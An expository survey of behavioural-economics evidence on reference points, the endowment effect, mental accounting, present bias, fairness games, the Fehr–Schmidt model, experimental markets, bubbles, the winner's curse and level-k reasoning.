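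In *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021), Neil Thakral and Linh Tô also used trip records. They found that extra income made drivers more likely to stop work if they had just earned it, and that the effect was weaker the earlier in the shift they had earned it. In the standard model, an extra $50 has the same effect whether it was earned at noon or at five. Thakral and Tô explain the difference by arguing that a driver's reference point adjusts during the day. After a profitable morning, the driver comes to expect a higher total, so by evening the early money no longer feels like a gain.

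This could explain much of the disagreement. A study that relates stopping to the whole day's income may find little effect, because it combines recent earnings with earlier ones, which matter much less. The fixed daily target proposed in 1997 does not seem to describe drivers in general, and Farber was right that most of them work more when the pay is higher. However, a smaller effect of recent earnings still appears in much better data.

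The reference-dependent account of taxi drivers' working hours has survived partly because it changed. The reference point was first a daily income target, then a pair of expectations about income and hours, and then an expectation that adjusts during the shift. Each version fitted the evidence better than the one before, but each was also more flexible, which made a good fit easier to achieve. Thakral and Tô estimated the speed of adjustment from the behaviour they wanted to explain, so a stricter test would apply their estimate, unchanged, to a different group of workers.

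## Ownership, self-control and fairness: findings of the 1980s and 1990s

In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler proposed that people count giving up something they own as a loss, and so ask more for it than they would have paid to get it. He named this the endowment effect. With possessions, researchers can set the reference point themselves by giving someone an object such as a mug, whereas they have to infer a taxi driver's reference point from when the driver goes home.

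In 1987 Thaler began writing a column called "Anomalies" for an economics journal. In *The Winner's Curse* (2025), he and Imas recall an early survey in which half the members of the American Economic Association said they read the column regularly. It covered ownership, self-control and fairness, and economists still argue about all three.

### Mugs for sale

Suppose experimenters hand out 22 mugs at random in a class of 44 and then open a market. In the rational-choice model, owning a mug makes you slightly richer but otherwise does not change what the mug is worth to you. After trading, the 22 students who like the mug most should each have one. About 11 of them will have received one at the start, so about 11 mugs should change hands.

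Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, ran a market at Cornell University for mugs that cost $6 in the bookstore. Each student marked the prices at which they would trade, and the experimenters set the market price where supply met demand. Four rounds produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75. The two prices did not converge with practice.

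The same students had already traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for cash, at a different value for each student. Over three rounds the students made 33 token trades, the number the model predicted. They evidently understood the forms, and no general habit of haggling kept them from trading.

Some early readers suspected that students were naming false prices to influence the market, so Kahneman and his colleagues repeated the experiment with a randomly drawn price that nobody could influence. They also added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. Choosers and sellers were in the same financial position, since both left with either a mug or money.

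| Students | Sellers' median | Choosers' median | Buyers' median | Trades predicted | Trades made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59, random price | $5.75 | none in this test | $2.25 | 14.5 | 6 |
| 77, with choosers | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 12.5 | 3 |
| 117, with choosers, price tags left on | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 19 | 1 |

Including choosers addresses an objection that Franciosi and colleagues (1996) raise against the simpler design, in which sellers got a free mug and buyers had to spend their own money. Sellers valued the mug at least twice as highly as choosers did, though neither group had to pay anything. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that people are reluctant to sell rather than to buy. The results from the group of 77 fit this conclusion well, but in the group of 117, choosers valued the mug 75% more than buyers did, which suggests some reluctance to part with money too.

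The endowment effect persisted in face-to-face bargaining. In each of 35 pairs of students, one member, chosen at random, was given a large chocolate bar and could sell it to the other. The student without the bar should have valued it more in about half the pairs, but only 7 bars were sold. Of the same pairs, 29 had just agreed a price for a ticket that could be redeemed for cash.

In an earlier experiment that involved no money, Jack Knetsch gave one class mugs and later offered to swap them for chocolate bars. He gave a second class chocolate bars and later offered to swap them for mugs, and he let a third class choose between the two. In the end, 89% of the students who started with a mug had one, compared with 56% of those who chose freely and 10% of those who started with chocolate. The rational-choice model predicts roughly the same share in all three classes.

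The gap between selling and buying prices can be much larger for things people rarely trade. In a 1974 survey, duck hunters said they would want $1,044 on average to give up a hypothetical right to hunt on some wetlands, but would pay $247 to get it. In *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell put the average ratio of selling to buying price at about 7 across all kinds of goods. A ratio of about 2 is more typical for ordinary goods. Thaler and Imas replicated the effect for their 2025 book.

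### Does loss aversion explain the gap?

The usual explanation applies the loss aversion coefficient, λ, to the mug. Suppose owning the mug would give someone as much pleasure as gaining G dollars. An owner who counts giving up the mug as a loss will ask λ × G for it, and a buyer who counts the money spent as a loss will offer G ÷ λ, so the selling price is λ² times the buying price.

With the random-price medians, the ratio is 5.75 ÷ 2.25, or 2.56, so λ is 1.6, close to the estimates from gambles. If buyers don't feel routine spending as a loss, the ratio equals λ, so λ is 2.56. The choosers' answers provide a check, because choosers compare one gain with another and so should answer G. In the group of 117, the sellers' and buyers' prices imply a G of $3.74, and the choosers said $3.50. The fit is poor in the group of 77, where the prices imply $4.52 and the choosers said $3.12.

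A sharper test is whether the people most averse to losses in gambles also show the largest gap. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked representative samples totalling 4,000 American adults to price lottery tickets both as buyers and as sellers. The gap appeared in every subgroup, but it was almost unrelated to loss aversion, however the researchers measured either one. People's selling prices also barely predicted their buying prices, although both supposedly start from the same G.

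This is a problem for the standard behavioural account, but other studies have found the missing correlation. Chapman and colleagues cite one by Simon Gächter, Eric Johnson and Andreas Herrmann, who found it among non-students in Germany, using a physical object. Student samples show it too. Caution is an alternative explanation that fits the American data. Someone who can say only that a ticket is worth between $2 and $5 may refuse to sell it below $5 or buy it above $2. That produces a gap between selling and buying prices without any special dislike of losses.

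### Do the procedures create it?

Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit preference reversals but confirmed them. He had more success against the endowment effect. In *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), he and Zeiler suspected that people misunderstand the random-price method. Subjects who treat it as haggling will name a high selling price and a low buying price, though neither can get them a better deal. Plott and Zeiler combined the safeguards they found in earlier studies, including anonymity, training and paid practice, and the gap for mugs disappeared.

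Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) followed the same procedures and confirmed the result for mugs. But they found a persistent gap for lottery tickets, both in their own data and in practice rounds that Plott and Zeiler had not published. In *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied that people in those rounds were still learning the method and gave many irrational answers. They wrote that they had claimed only that the well-known mug experiments don't support the endowment theory.

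Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to reproduce Plott and Zeiler's mug result. The gap persisted after training, even among subjects who had made no clear mistakes during practice. Brown and Cohen, in *Does anonymity affect the willingness to accept and willingness to pay gap?*, did reproduce the result. They found a gap with conventional procedures but none with Plott and Zeiler's, whether or not subjects were anonymous.

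So training often removes the gap for mugs, and confusion probably accounts for some of it in untrained subjects. Confusion about prices can't explain Knetsch's swaps, which involved no prices. In 2007 Plott and Zeiler also eliminated the reluctance to swap, partly by avoiding any suggestion that the experimenter had chosen the first item as a gift. People may reasonably assume that such a gift is the better item. But playing down ownership could also stop people from feeling that they are losing something, in which case loss aversion would also predict no gap. The mug experiments alone can't separate these explanations.

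The reference point may instead be what people expect to keep. In *Expectations as Endowments*, Fuster and Ericson gave people an item and varied their chance of being allowed to exchange it. People with a lower chance were more likely to choose to keep it. Ori Heffetz and John List later varied expectations in a similar way and found little effect.

Reviewers disagree about why people are reluctant to trade what they own. *The Endowment Effect* (Ericson and Fuster, 2014) treats loss aversion as still the leading explanation, though perhaps with several reference points at once. *What Explains Observed Reluctance to Trade?* (Zeiler, 2018) catalogues more than 150 studies and concludes that no theory is the leading explanation, and that the reluctance itself is too unstable to count as a general fact about people. List, for instance, found that experienced traders behave largely as the standard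 model predicts. Given the American survey, Zeiler seems right about the explanation, but she is too sceptical about the existence of the gap, at least for untrained people and ordinary procedures, where it appears repeatedly.

### Mental accounting

The rational-choice model treats money as fungible, meaning that a dollar is worth the same whatever its source or label. In what Thaler called mental accounting, people instead sort money and outcomes into separate accounts, such as rent, holidays or winnings, and judge each account by itself.

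In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre and finding that they had lost either a $10 note or a ticket they had bought for $10. Of those who imagined losing the note, 88% said they would still buy a $10 ticket. Only 46% of those who imagined losing the ticket said they would buy another. In both cases the person is $10 poorer and must decide whether the play is worth $10. Apparently people count the lost ticket, but not the lost note, towards the cost of the play, which then seems to be $20.

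Those answers were hypothetical, but grocery records show something similar. Justine Hastings and Jesse Shapiro (2018) studied American families who received food stamps, which they could spend only on food. Most such families spend more than the value of the stamps on food anyway, so the stamps free up cash and, if families treat money as fungible, should have the same effect as cash. Hastings and Shapiro estimated that an extra $100 in stamps raised food spending by $50 to $60, while an extra $100 in cash raised it by $10 at most.

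The theory is less precise than prospect theory because it doesn't specify in advance which accounts a person keeps or when they close. It can still help explain why some studies found that people take more risks after losing money while others found that they take fewer. Imas proposed that people gamble to recover a loss while the account is open and become more careful once they have closed it and accepted the loss.

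Separate accounts can also help people control their spending. A person who worries about overspending may put the rent money in a jar and refuse to use it for anything else.

### Present bias

Someone who follows Samuelson's formula keeps to their plans and has no use for the jar. David Laibson's 1997 model, which adapts a formula that Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had used in 1968, adds one number, β:

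U = u(c₀) + β[δu(c₁) + δ²u(c₂) + …]

When β is 1, this is Samuelson's model. When it is below 1, everything later than today loses an extra slice of value, and the person has a present bias. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent in prospect theory.)

With β = 0.7, δ = 1 and utility equal to money, a person offered 100 today or 110 tomorrow compares 100 with 0.7 × 110 = 77 and takes the 100. Offered 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 days, the same person compares 0.7 × 100 = 70 with 77 and plans to wait for the 110. When day 30 arrives, the choice is again between 100 now and 110 tomorrow, so the person abandons the plan and takes the 100.

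The standard model can explain the first choice on its own, but only with an absurdly high discount rate. Someone who discounts at a constant rate and prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow must discount the future by at least 9% a day, so a trillion dollars in a year would be worth less than a tenth of a cent to them now. With β, the model can describe people who are impatient about today but still care about next year.

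The model also explains procrastination. Suppose a tax return takes 10 units of effort today or 11 tomorrow. Tomorrow's effort feels like 0.7 × 11 = 7.7, so the person puts the return off, and the next day the calculation is the same. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) distinguished naive people, who believe each time that they will do the task tomorrow, from sophisticated people, who know they won't. A naive person may buy a gym membership and hardly use it. Only a sophisticated person would want a deadline or a lock.

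### Choosing a locked account

Reversals in a survey don't prove present bias. People may doubt that the experimenter will turn up with the money next month, be short of cash now but not expect to be later, or answer carelessly. None of these would make them want to restrict their own choices, so a wish for commitment is better evidence of present bias.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested whether people would choose to restrict access to their own savings. Working with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao, they surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or amount they had set. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so it was worse for anyone without a self-control problem or some other reason to keep money out of reach.

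Of the 710, 202 (28%) opened one. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept than other women, though the estimate was only marginally significant. For men the difference was about 5 points and could easily have been chance. Married women were no more likely to accept than single women, which counts against one explanation the researchers considered, that women wanted to hide money from their husbands. The researchers suggest instead that women, who manage the money in most households there, are more aware of their present bias.

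After a year, clients offered a lock on their savings had saved an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group, or roughly 80% of what they had held before. That estimate was only marginally significant. Half the locked accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos, so a minority of clients did most of the extra saving. Another group was visited and encouraged to save in their ordinary accounts. The average difference in savings between this group and those offered a lock was too imprecise to rule out chance, although those offered a lock were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

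The clients gave up access to their money but paid nothing to do so, apart from a small fee if they chose a locked box. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the same region a commitment that could cost them money. The smokers could deposit money for six months and would lose it if they then failed a urine test for nicotine. Only 11% signed up. A year after the start, those who had received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass a surprise test than those who had not.

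Commitment can also backfire. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* describes another Philippine account, in which savers promised regular instalments and chose their own penalty for missing them. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and paid the penalty. People who only partly understand their lack of self-control may choose a penalty too small to keep them saving. J-PAL (2021), a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, reviewed twelve evaluations of commitment savings and found no design that suited everyone.

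### Stronger for effort than for money

Most early evidence for present bias came from choices between sums of money, but the model concerns consumption. Someone who receives $100 today need not spend it today. If people can borrow and save, even a strongly present-biased person should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates.

Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) therefore had about 100 students divide both money and tedious computer tasks, which can't be banked like money, between an earlier and a later date. They estimated β at about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort. In the example above, a person with a β of 0.97 values tomorrow's 110 at about 107 and waits. With a β of 0.89, tomorrow's 110 is worth about 98, so the reversal returns, but only narrowly. A β of 0.7 illustrates the reversal clearly but is well below these estimates.

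When committing to an earlier work plan was free, 59% of the students wanted to do so, but hardly any did when it cost 25 cents. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) pooled 220 estimates from 28 papers that used this method, in which people divide money or work between dates. On average, people were present-biased, and more so for effort and other non-monetary rewards than for money. There were signs of modest publication bias, and correcting for it narrowed the difference between effort and money. On this evidence, present bias is real but mild for the average person, though its effects add up when the same choice recurs every day.

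### Splitting money with strangers

In Laibson's model, savers still care only about themselves, now and later. The ultimatum game, which Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze introduced in 1982, tests that assumption. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. A self-interested responder should therefore accept even one cent, and a self-interested proposer who realises this should offer only that.

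Hessel Oosterbeek, Randolph Sloof and Gijs van de Kuilen (2004) combined the results of 37 papers on the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of a sum of money and both get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. The average offer was 40% of the money, and responders rejected 16% of offers. They turn down offers below a fifth of the money about half the time. These results are far from the prediction for purely self-interested players, who would offer almost nothing and accept any positive amount.

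A selfish proposer who expects low offers to be rejected will also offer a decent share, so generous offers in the ultimatum game don't prove generosity. In the dictator game, the other player must accept whatever the first gives, so self-interest predicts a gift of zero. Christoph Engel (2011) reviewed more than 600 versions of the game and found that dictators gave 28% on average and 36% of them gave nothing. The gap between that 28% and the 40% offered in ultimatum games suggests that fear of rejection explains part of the ultimatum offers but not most of them.

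The dictator result, however, is sensitive to the options offered. List (2007) let some dictators take money from the other player as well as give it, and the share who gave anything roughly halved. If dictators had a fixed concern for the other player's payoff, adding an option they don't use should not change whether they give. Many dictators seem to want to avoid looking as selfish as the rules allow.

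In a typical public-goods game, four people each have 20 tokens, and every token put in a common pot pays 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. Contributing a token therefore costs the giver a net 0.6 tokens and earns the group 1.6 in total. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, but any one of them could get more by holding back. If players are purely self-interested, they should contribute nothing.

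People typically contribute about half of their tokens in the first round and less in later rounds. In twelve experiments compiled by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, 73% of players gave nothing in the final round. The prediction that players will be selfish is badly wrong for newcomers but fairly accurate for people who have watched others hold back. In 2000 Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay to fine each other after each round. A selfish player would never spend money on this, but many players did, and contributions rose instead of falling.

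### The Fehr–Schmidt model

In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple formula for these results. People in their model are still rational, but they dislike unequal outcomes. For a person who gets x when the other player gets y,

U = x − a × (y − x) if the other player has more

U = x − b × (x − y) if the other player has less

Here *a* measures how much someone minds being behind, and *b* how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *b* is no larger than *a* and below 1.

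Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10. Accepting gives the responder a utility of 2 − a × (8 − 2), or 2 − 6a. Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, so its utility is 0. The responder therefore rejects the offer if a is above ⅓ and accepts it if a is lower. With a = 0.5, for example, accepting would give a utility of −1. An even split involves no inequality, so every responder accepts it.

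The formula also predicts what happens when self-interested and fair-minded people meet. In the public-goods game above, one player who is sure to contribute nothing is enough to stop the other three from contributing, even if they would gladly do so in like-minded company, because they dislike earning less than the free-rider more than they dislike earning more than each other. If players can fine one another, those same people have a motive to punish. When several proposers compete for one responder, the responder ends up with nearly everything, because no single proposer can make the outcome fair and each might as well try to win. In such a market fair-minded people act as if they were selfish, which would explain why the standard model works well there.

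Some of the formula's predictions are also clearly wrong. A dictator with b above ½ should give exactly half and one with b below ½ should give nothing, yet over 40% of the dictators in Engel's data did neither. The formula also leaves out intentions, so it predicts the same response to an offer with the same payoffs, whatever else the proposer could have offered. Armin Falk, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2003) found that 44% of responders rejected an offer of 2 out of 10 when the proposer could have offered an even split, but only 18% rejected it when the proposer had no alternative.

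### Other societies and higher stakes

Most of these players were students in rich countries. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) took the ultimatum game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ran from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera. The Machiguenga accepted almost every offer, however low. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, people often rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers were higher where people traded more in markets and worked together more in daily life. The selfish prediction did not hold in any of the societies, but a taste for even splits is evidently not universal.

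Rejecting a $2 offer in the ultimatum game also costs the responder little. Lisa Cameron (1999) ran the game in Indonesia with stakes of up to about three months of participants' spending. Offers hardly changed, and responders became somewhat readier to accept. Since few proposers made low offers, she could not learn much about how people would respond to them. Steffen Andersen, Seda Ertaç, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2011) addressed this problem in villages in north-east India by wording the instructions to encourage low offers. When the stakes were largest, at 20,000 rupees or about 1,600 hours' pay, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer.

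People will evidently give up money for fairness, but they are much less willing to when it costs them several weeks' wages. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't accommodate this difference, because multiplying all the payoffs by a thousand leaves the responder's threshold at a = ⅓, so the same people should reject.

### Binmore and Shaked's objection

The game theorists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked (2010) criticised how Fehr and Schmidt had tested the model. To make predictions, Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that a is 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for the remaining 10%, with a similar spread for b. Binmore and Shaked objected that the ultimatum data were not enough to determine these numbers, that Fehr and Schmidt had been selective about which results they compared with the model, and that they had changed their assumptions in later work. A proper test would estimate the numbers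 from one set of experiments and then use them to predict the results of another.

Fehr and Schmidt replied in the same journal. They wrote that they had aimed in 1999 to show that one plausible mix of people could account for both fairness in bargaining and apparent selfishness in markets, and that they had kept that mix the same across the games they discussed. They rejected the charge of selective reporting and pointed out that they had described cases the model gets wrong.

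The complaint about method has merit, even if the accusation does not, because Fehr and Schmidt chose their numbers with the ultimatum results in mind, so those results can't also count as a test. With these numbers, 70% of responders would reject an offer of $2 out of $10, which is more than experiments usually find.

Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann (2011) came closer to the test that Binmore and Shaked wanted. They measured a and b for each person in two games and used them to predict the same person's behaviour in other games, including a public-goods game. The model predicted the group's overall behaviour reasonably well, but predicted much less well which individuals would cooperate.

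## Whether markets and experience remove departures from rationality

Most of the people who refused to sell mugs or turned down low offers were beginners playing for small sums. Defenders of the rational-choice model reply that markets are different because competition takes money away from people who make mistakes, large sums give people a reason to think, and people learn from their mistakes with practice. If they are right, errors could be common in the laboratory and still have little effect on prices or on people who trade for a living.

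### Double auctions

The best evidence for this defence comes from the economist Vernon Smith, who began running classroom markets at Purdue University in 1955. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), he describes giving each buyer a card with the highest price they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and each seller a card with the lowest price they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. Buyers called out bids, sellers called out offers, and anyone on the other side could accept them. Economists call this a double auction, and stock exchanges work in much the same way.

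In Smith's first test, the cards given to the 11 buyers and the 11 sellers each ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade. At $2.25 there are seven willing sellers but only five willing buyers, so competition among sellers should push the price down. Below $2, competition among buyers should push it up. The theory therefore predicts six trades at $2. The average prices over five rounds were $1.80, $1.86, $2.02, $2.03 and $2.03, with five to seven trades in each round. In another test, where the predicted price was $3.40, the average rose from $2.12 in the first round to $3.34 in the sixth.

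The traders had no money at stake and knew only their own cards and the prices they heard. Zheng, Martinelli and Wang note in *Competition with indivisibilities and few traders* that laboratory double auctions reach the competitive price with as few as eight traders, although economic theory usually assumes a very large number. Teachers have since run thousands of these markets, and prices usually finish within a few per cent of the predicted price.

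Experimental markets do not always reach the predicted price. In one of Smith's tests, every seller had the same minimum price of $3.10. The predicted price was also $3.10, which would have left sellers with no profit, but the average price settled at $3.32. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* used similarly lopsided markets. Prices still converged when traders were told everyone's values and costs, but consistently failed to converge when some traders had market power, meaning they could move the price by holding back from trading.

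A market can produce the outcome that the rational-choice model predicts without making its traders more rational. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed this in 1993 by replacing the people in a double auction with computer programs that named random prices, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs still captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. The auction's rules account for much of this result, because a buyer who values the good highly can outbid one who values it less, even if neither has a strategy.

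### Practice and high stakes

The economist John List studied whether experience also changes how traders behave. At a sports-card show in Florida, he gave each of 148 people one of two baseball souvenirs of similar value at random, then offered to swap it for the other. Without an endowment effect, about half should have accepted. He reported in 2003 that about 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23% of ordinary visitors. Visitors who traded often behaved much like the dealers.

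People who feel no attachment to their possessions may be more likely to become dealers. List went back to some of the visitors months later and found that those who had traded more in the meantime had become more willing to swap. In a later experiment, he induced a randomly chosen group to trade more, and they also became less reluctant to swap. Dealers also swapped mugs and chocolate bars freely, so their experience with cards evidently carried over to other goods.

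It is less clear what traders learn from experience. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, distinguish uncertainty about which item one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, such as a fear of being cheated. They made some people give up their item in a series of practice exchanges, and these people were no longer reluctant to swap in a later test. On this account, experience teaches people that trading is safe, but need not make them less averse to losses. People who always keep what they have will never find this out, so a market where trading is optional may teach them very little.

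Professional experience does not remove every anomaly. Michael Haigh and List (2005) offered Chicago futures and options traders a series of bets that were favourable on average but usually lost. The traders staked about 75% of their money when they saw results in blocks of three, and about 45% when they saw every result. The bets were the same, but traders saw losses more often when they saw every result. Students showed the same pattern less strongly.

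High stakes have done little to reduce errors of reasoning. Benjamin Enke, Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people often get wrong, including one on Bayes' rule like the medical test described earlier. Some students could earn more than a month's income for a correct answer. These students spent about 40% longer on the problems, but their answers improved slightly or not at all. Large sums do reduce the rejection of low ultimatum offers, as they did among the Indian villagers, but there the responder only has to decide whether fairness is worth giving up the money. A reasoning problem requires the right method, and people who try harder for a larger reward may still not know it.

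### Bubbles in the laboratory

Traders in Smith's early markets could not resell what they bought, whereas buyers of shares can, so they have to guess what other people will pay later. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams tested markets that allowed resale. Traders received cash and shares, and each share paid a dividend at the end of every period, for 15 or 30 periods. Everyone knew the possible dividends and their probabilities.

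In one common version, the dividend is 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, an average of 24 cents. With 15 dividends to come, a share is worth 15 × 24 cents = $3.60. Its value falls by 24 cents after each payment, reaching zero after the last one. If traders are rational, and know that the others are, the price should match this value at each stage, less any discount for risk.

In 14 of the 22 experiments run by Smith, Suchanek and Williams, prices rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Other researchers have reproduced the result many times. *A Review of Research into Smith, Suchanek and Williams Markets* covers 33 published articles and 25 working papers. Some traders were probably confused because the asset lost value on a fixed schedule, which few real assets do. Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl (2012) found that bubbles shrank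 considerably when they called the asset a share in a gold mine that was running out.

Experience helps too. Smith and his colleagues found fewer bubbles when the traders were experienced, and Porter and Smith write in *Stock Market Bubbles in the Laboratory* that only experience shared by the whole group had reliably brought prices to the value of the dividends. The group plausibly matters because a trader who has lived through a crash may still buy at too high a price if newcomers are likely to pay even more. However, Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore (2005) replaced some members of experienced groups with beginners and still found that bubbles were rare or small, so not every trader needs to be experienced.

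This learning does not carry over well to changed markets. In 2008 Smith, with Reshmaan Hussam and David Porter, took traders who had stopped producing bubbles and gave them more cash and a wider range of dividends, and the bubbles came back. Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018), in *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, used a different design. Participants in one experiment traded with each other, while those in another only forecast prices and a computer traded for them. Large bubbles persisted in both experiments when the markets were repeated. Prices among the traders stayed too high for long stretches, while the forecasters produced booms and busts. Experience therefore seems to prevent bubbles when people face the same market again with the same traders. Real investors rarely do, since years can pass between crashes and new investors arrive in the meantime.

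### The winner's curse

Auctions should be a harder test for careless bidders, because a mistake costs money at once. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Suppose an oil field is worth $100 million, and each company's geologists produce an estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere between $80 million and $120 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of them is not. With N companies, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of

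20 × (N − 1) / (N + 1) million dollars.

On average, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by $10 million with three bidders and by $15 million with seven. If each company bids $5 million below its own estimate to leave room for a modest profit, the winner loses an average of $5 million against two rivals and $10 million against six. To break even, companies must bid below their estimates by the full $10 million or $15 million. A rational bidder makes this correction by assuming that its estimate is the highest, since its bid matters only if it wins. The winner's curse is the loss, or the disappointing profit, of bidders who don't make the correction.

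Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield described the problem in 1971. In a 1988 "Anomalies" column, Thaler reviewed the experiments that followed. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8, to classes of business students in Boston. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions.

John Kagel and Dan Levin ran auctions like the oil example, in which people could practise and were paid according to their results. In groups of three to five, bidders earned about 65% of the profit the rational model predicts. In groups of six or seven, they lost $0.88 per auction, against a predicted profit of $4.68, because they bid more aggressively when they faced more rivals and should have bid more cautiously. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts regularly, did no better than students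 in a similar experiment. Kagel, Levin and Douglas Dyer suggested that the managers relied on rules of thumb that protected them in their own business but not in the laboratory.

Samuelson and Bazerman also devised a version with a single bidder. You are offering to buy a company whose value to its present owners is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 a share. It is worth 50% more to you. The owners know the value and will accept any offer that is at least that high. Most people reason that the company is worth $50 on average, and so $75 to them, and offer between $50 and $75.

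If you offer $60, the owners accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. An accepted company is therefore worth $30 to them and $45 to you on average, so you lose an average of $15. You lose on average with any offer B above zero, because the average accepted company is worth 1.5 × B/2, or 0.75B, to you. The best offer is therefore zero, but over 90% of subjects offered more, whether or not real money was at stake. When 69 business students at Northwestern University played 20 rounds and saw the result of each, only five learned to offer a dollar or less.

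The oil industry's own record is more ambiguous. Walter Mead and colleagues examined 1,223 leases in the Gulf of Mexico from 1954 to 1969 and found that companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease, at a discount rate of 12.5%. Kenneth Hendricks, Robert Porter and Bryan Boudreau used a lower rate and other assumptions and found profits. They also calculated how much each of 18 major bidders would have earned by scaling all its bids up or down. Twelve of the 18 had bid too much, and Texaco would have done best by bidding 15% of what it did. The companies may have avoided losses, but many evidently did not bid as the rational model predicts.

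### Guessing games and level-k reasoning

Bidders and traders in a bubble need to predict what other people will do, and guessing games isolate this problem. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Two-thirds of the average can't exceed 67, so no rational player picks more than that. If everyone knows this, nobody should pick more than 44. Repeating the reasoning lowers the limit to 30 and eventually to 0, which is the only equilibrium.

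When Rosemarie Nagel (1995) asked students in Bonn to choose a number from 0 to 100, with the prize going to whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average, the average first guess was about 37, and hardly anyone chose the equilibrium of 0. In 1997 Thaler ran the game as a competition in the Financial Times with a prize of two airline tickets to the United States. The average was 18.9, so the winning guess was 13, and someone who had worked out the equilibrium and entered 0 would have lost.

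Nagel, and separately Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, explained such results with what is now called the level-k model. A level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is at level 1 and picks 22, and a level-3 player picks 15. Guesses in first rounds often cluster around 33 and 22. Each player chooses sensibly given their beliefs about the others, but those beliefs are wrong.

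With repetition, guesses fall towards 0, as defenders of the rational model would expect. Nagel found that players kept thinking one or two steps ahead, starting each time from the previous round's average. Their guesses approached the equilibrium because that average kept falling, not because they were reasoning more deeply.

The level-k model can also account for the winner's curse, as Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri pointed out in 2007. A level-1 bidder believes that the others bid at random. Winning against random bids is not evidence that the bidder's own estimate is too high, so the bidder sees no reason to correct for an overestimate.

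A single guess is easy to fit if a researcher can assign any level to any player. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) therefore had 88 people play 16 different guessing games, in which each type of player would make a distinctive series of guesses. About half the players matched one type exactly in at least seven games. Of these 43 players, 20 were at level 1, 12 at level 2 and 3 at level 3, while 8 played the equilibrium. That many exact matches is impressive, but the other half's guesses are only loosely explained. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber (2015) found that a person's level in one family of games poorly predicted their level in another. The levels seem to describe how people approach a particular game better than they describe lasting differences in ability.

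Guessing games also show why a few rational players may not be enough to correct a market. A rational player who expects the others to guess 30 should guess about 20 rather than the equilibrium value of 0, and so moves towards their mistake. Similarly, a trader who recognises a bubble but expects it to last another month can profit by buying. In other markets, rational players offset other people's errors. For example, a firm that expects too many restaurants to open in a town will stay out.

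### Prices that are hard to beat

The stock market should suit the rational model well, because it has professional traders, enormous sums at stake and constant practice. The Chicago economist Eugene Fama named the efficient market hypothesis. In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, Thaler and Imas (2025) divide it into two claims: that nobody can beat the market over a long period, and that share prices reflect the true value of companies.

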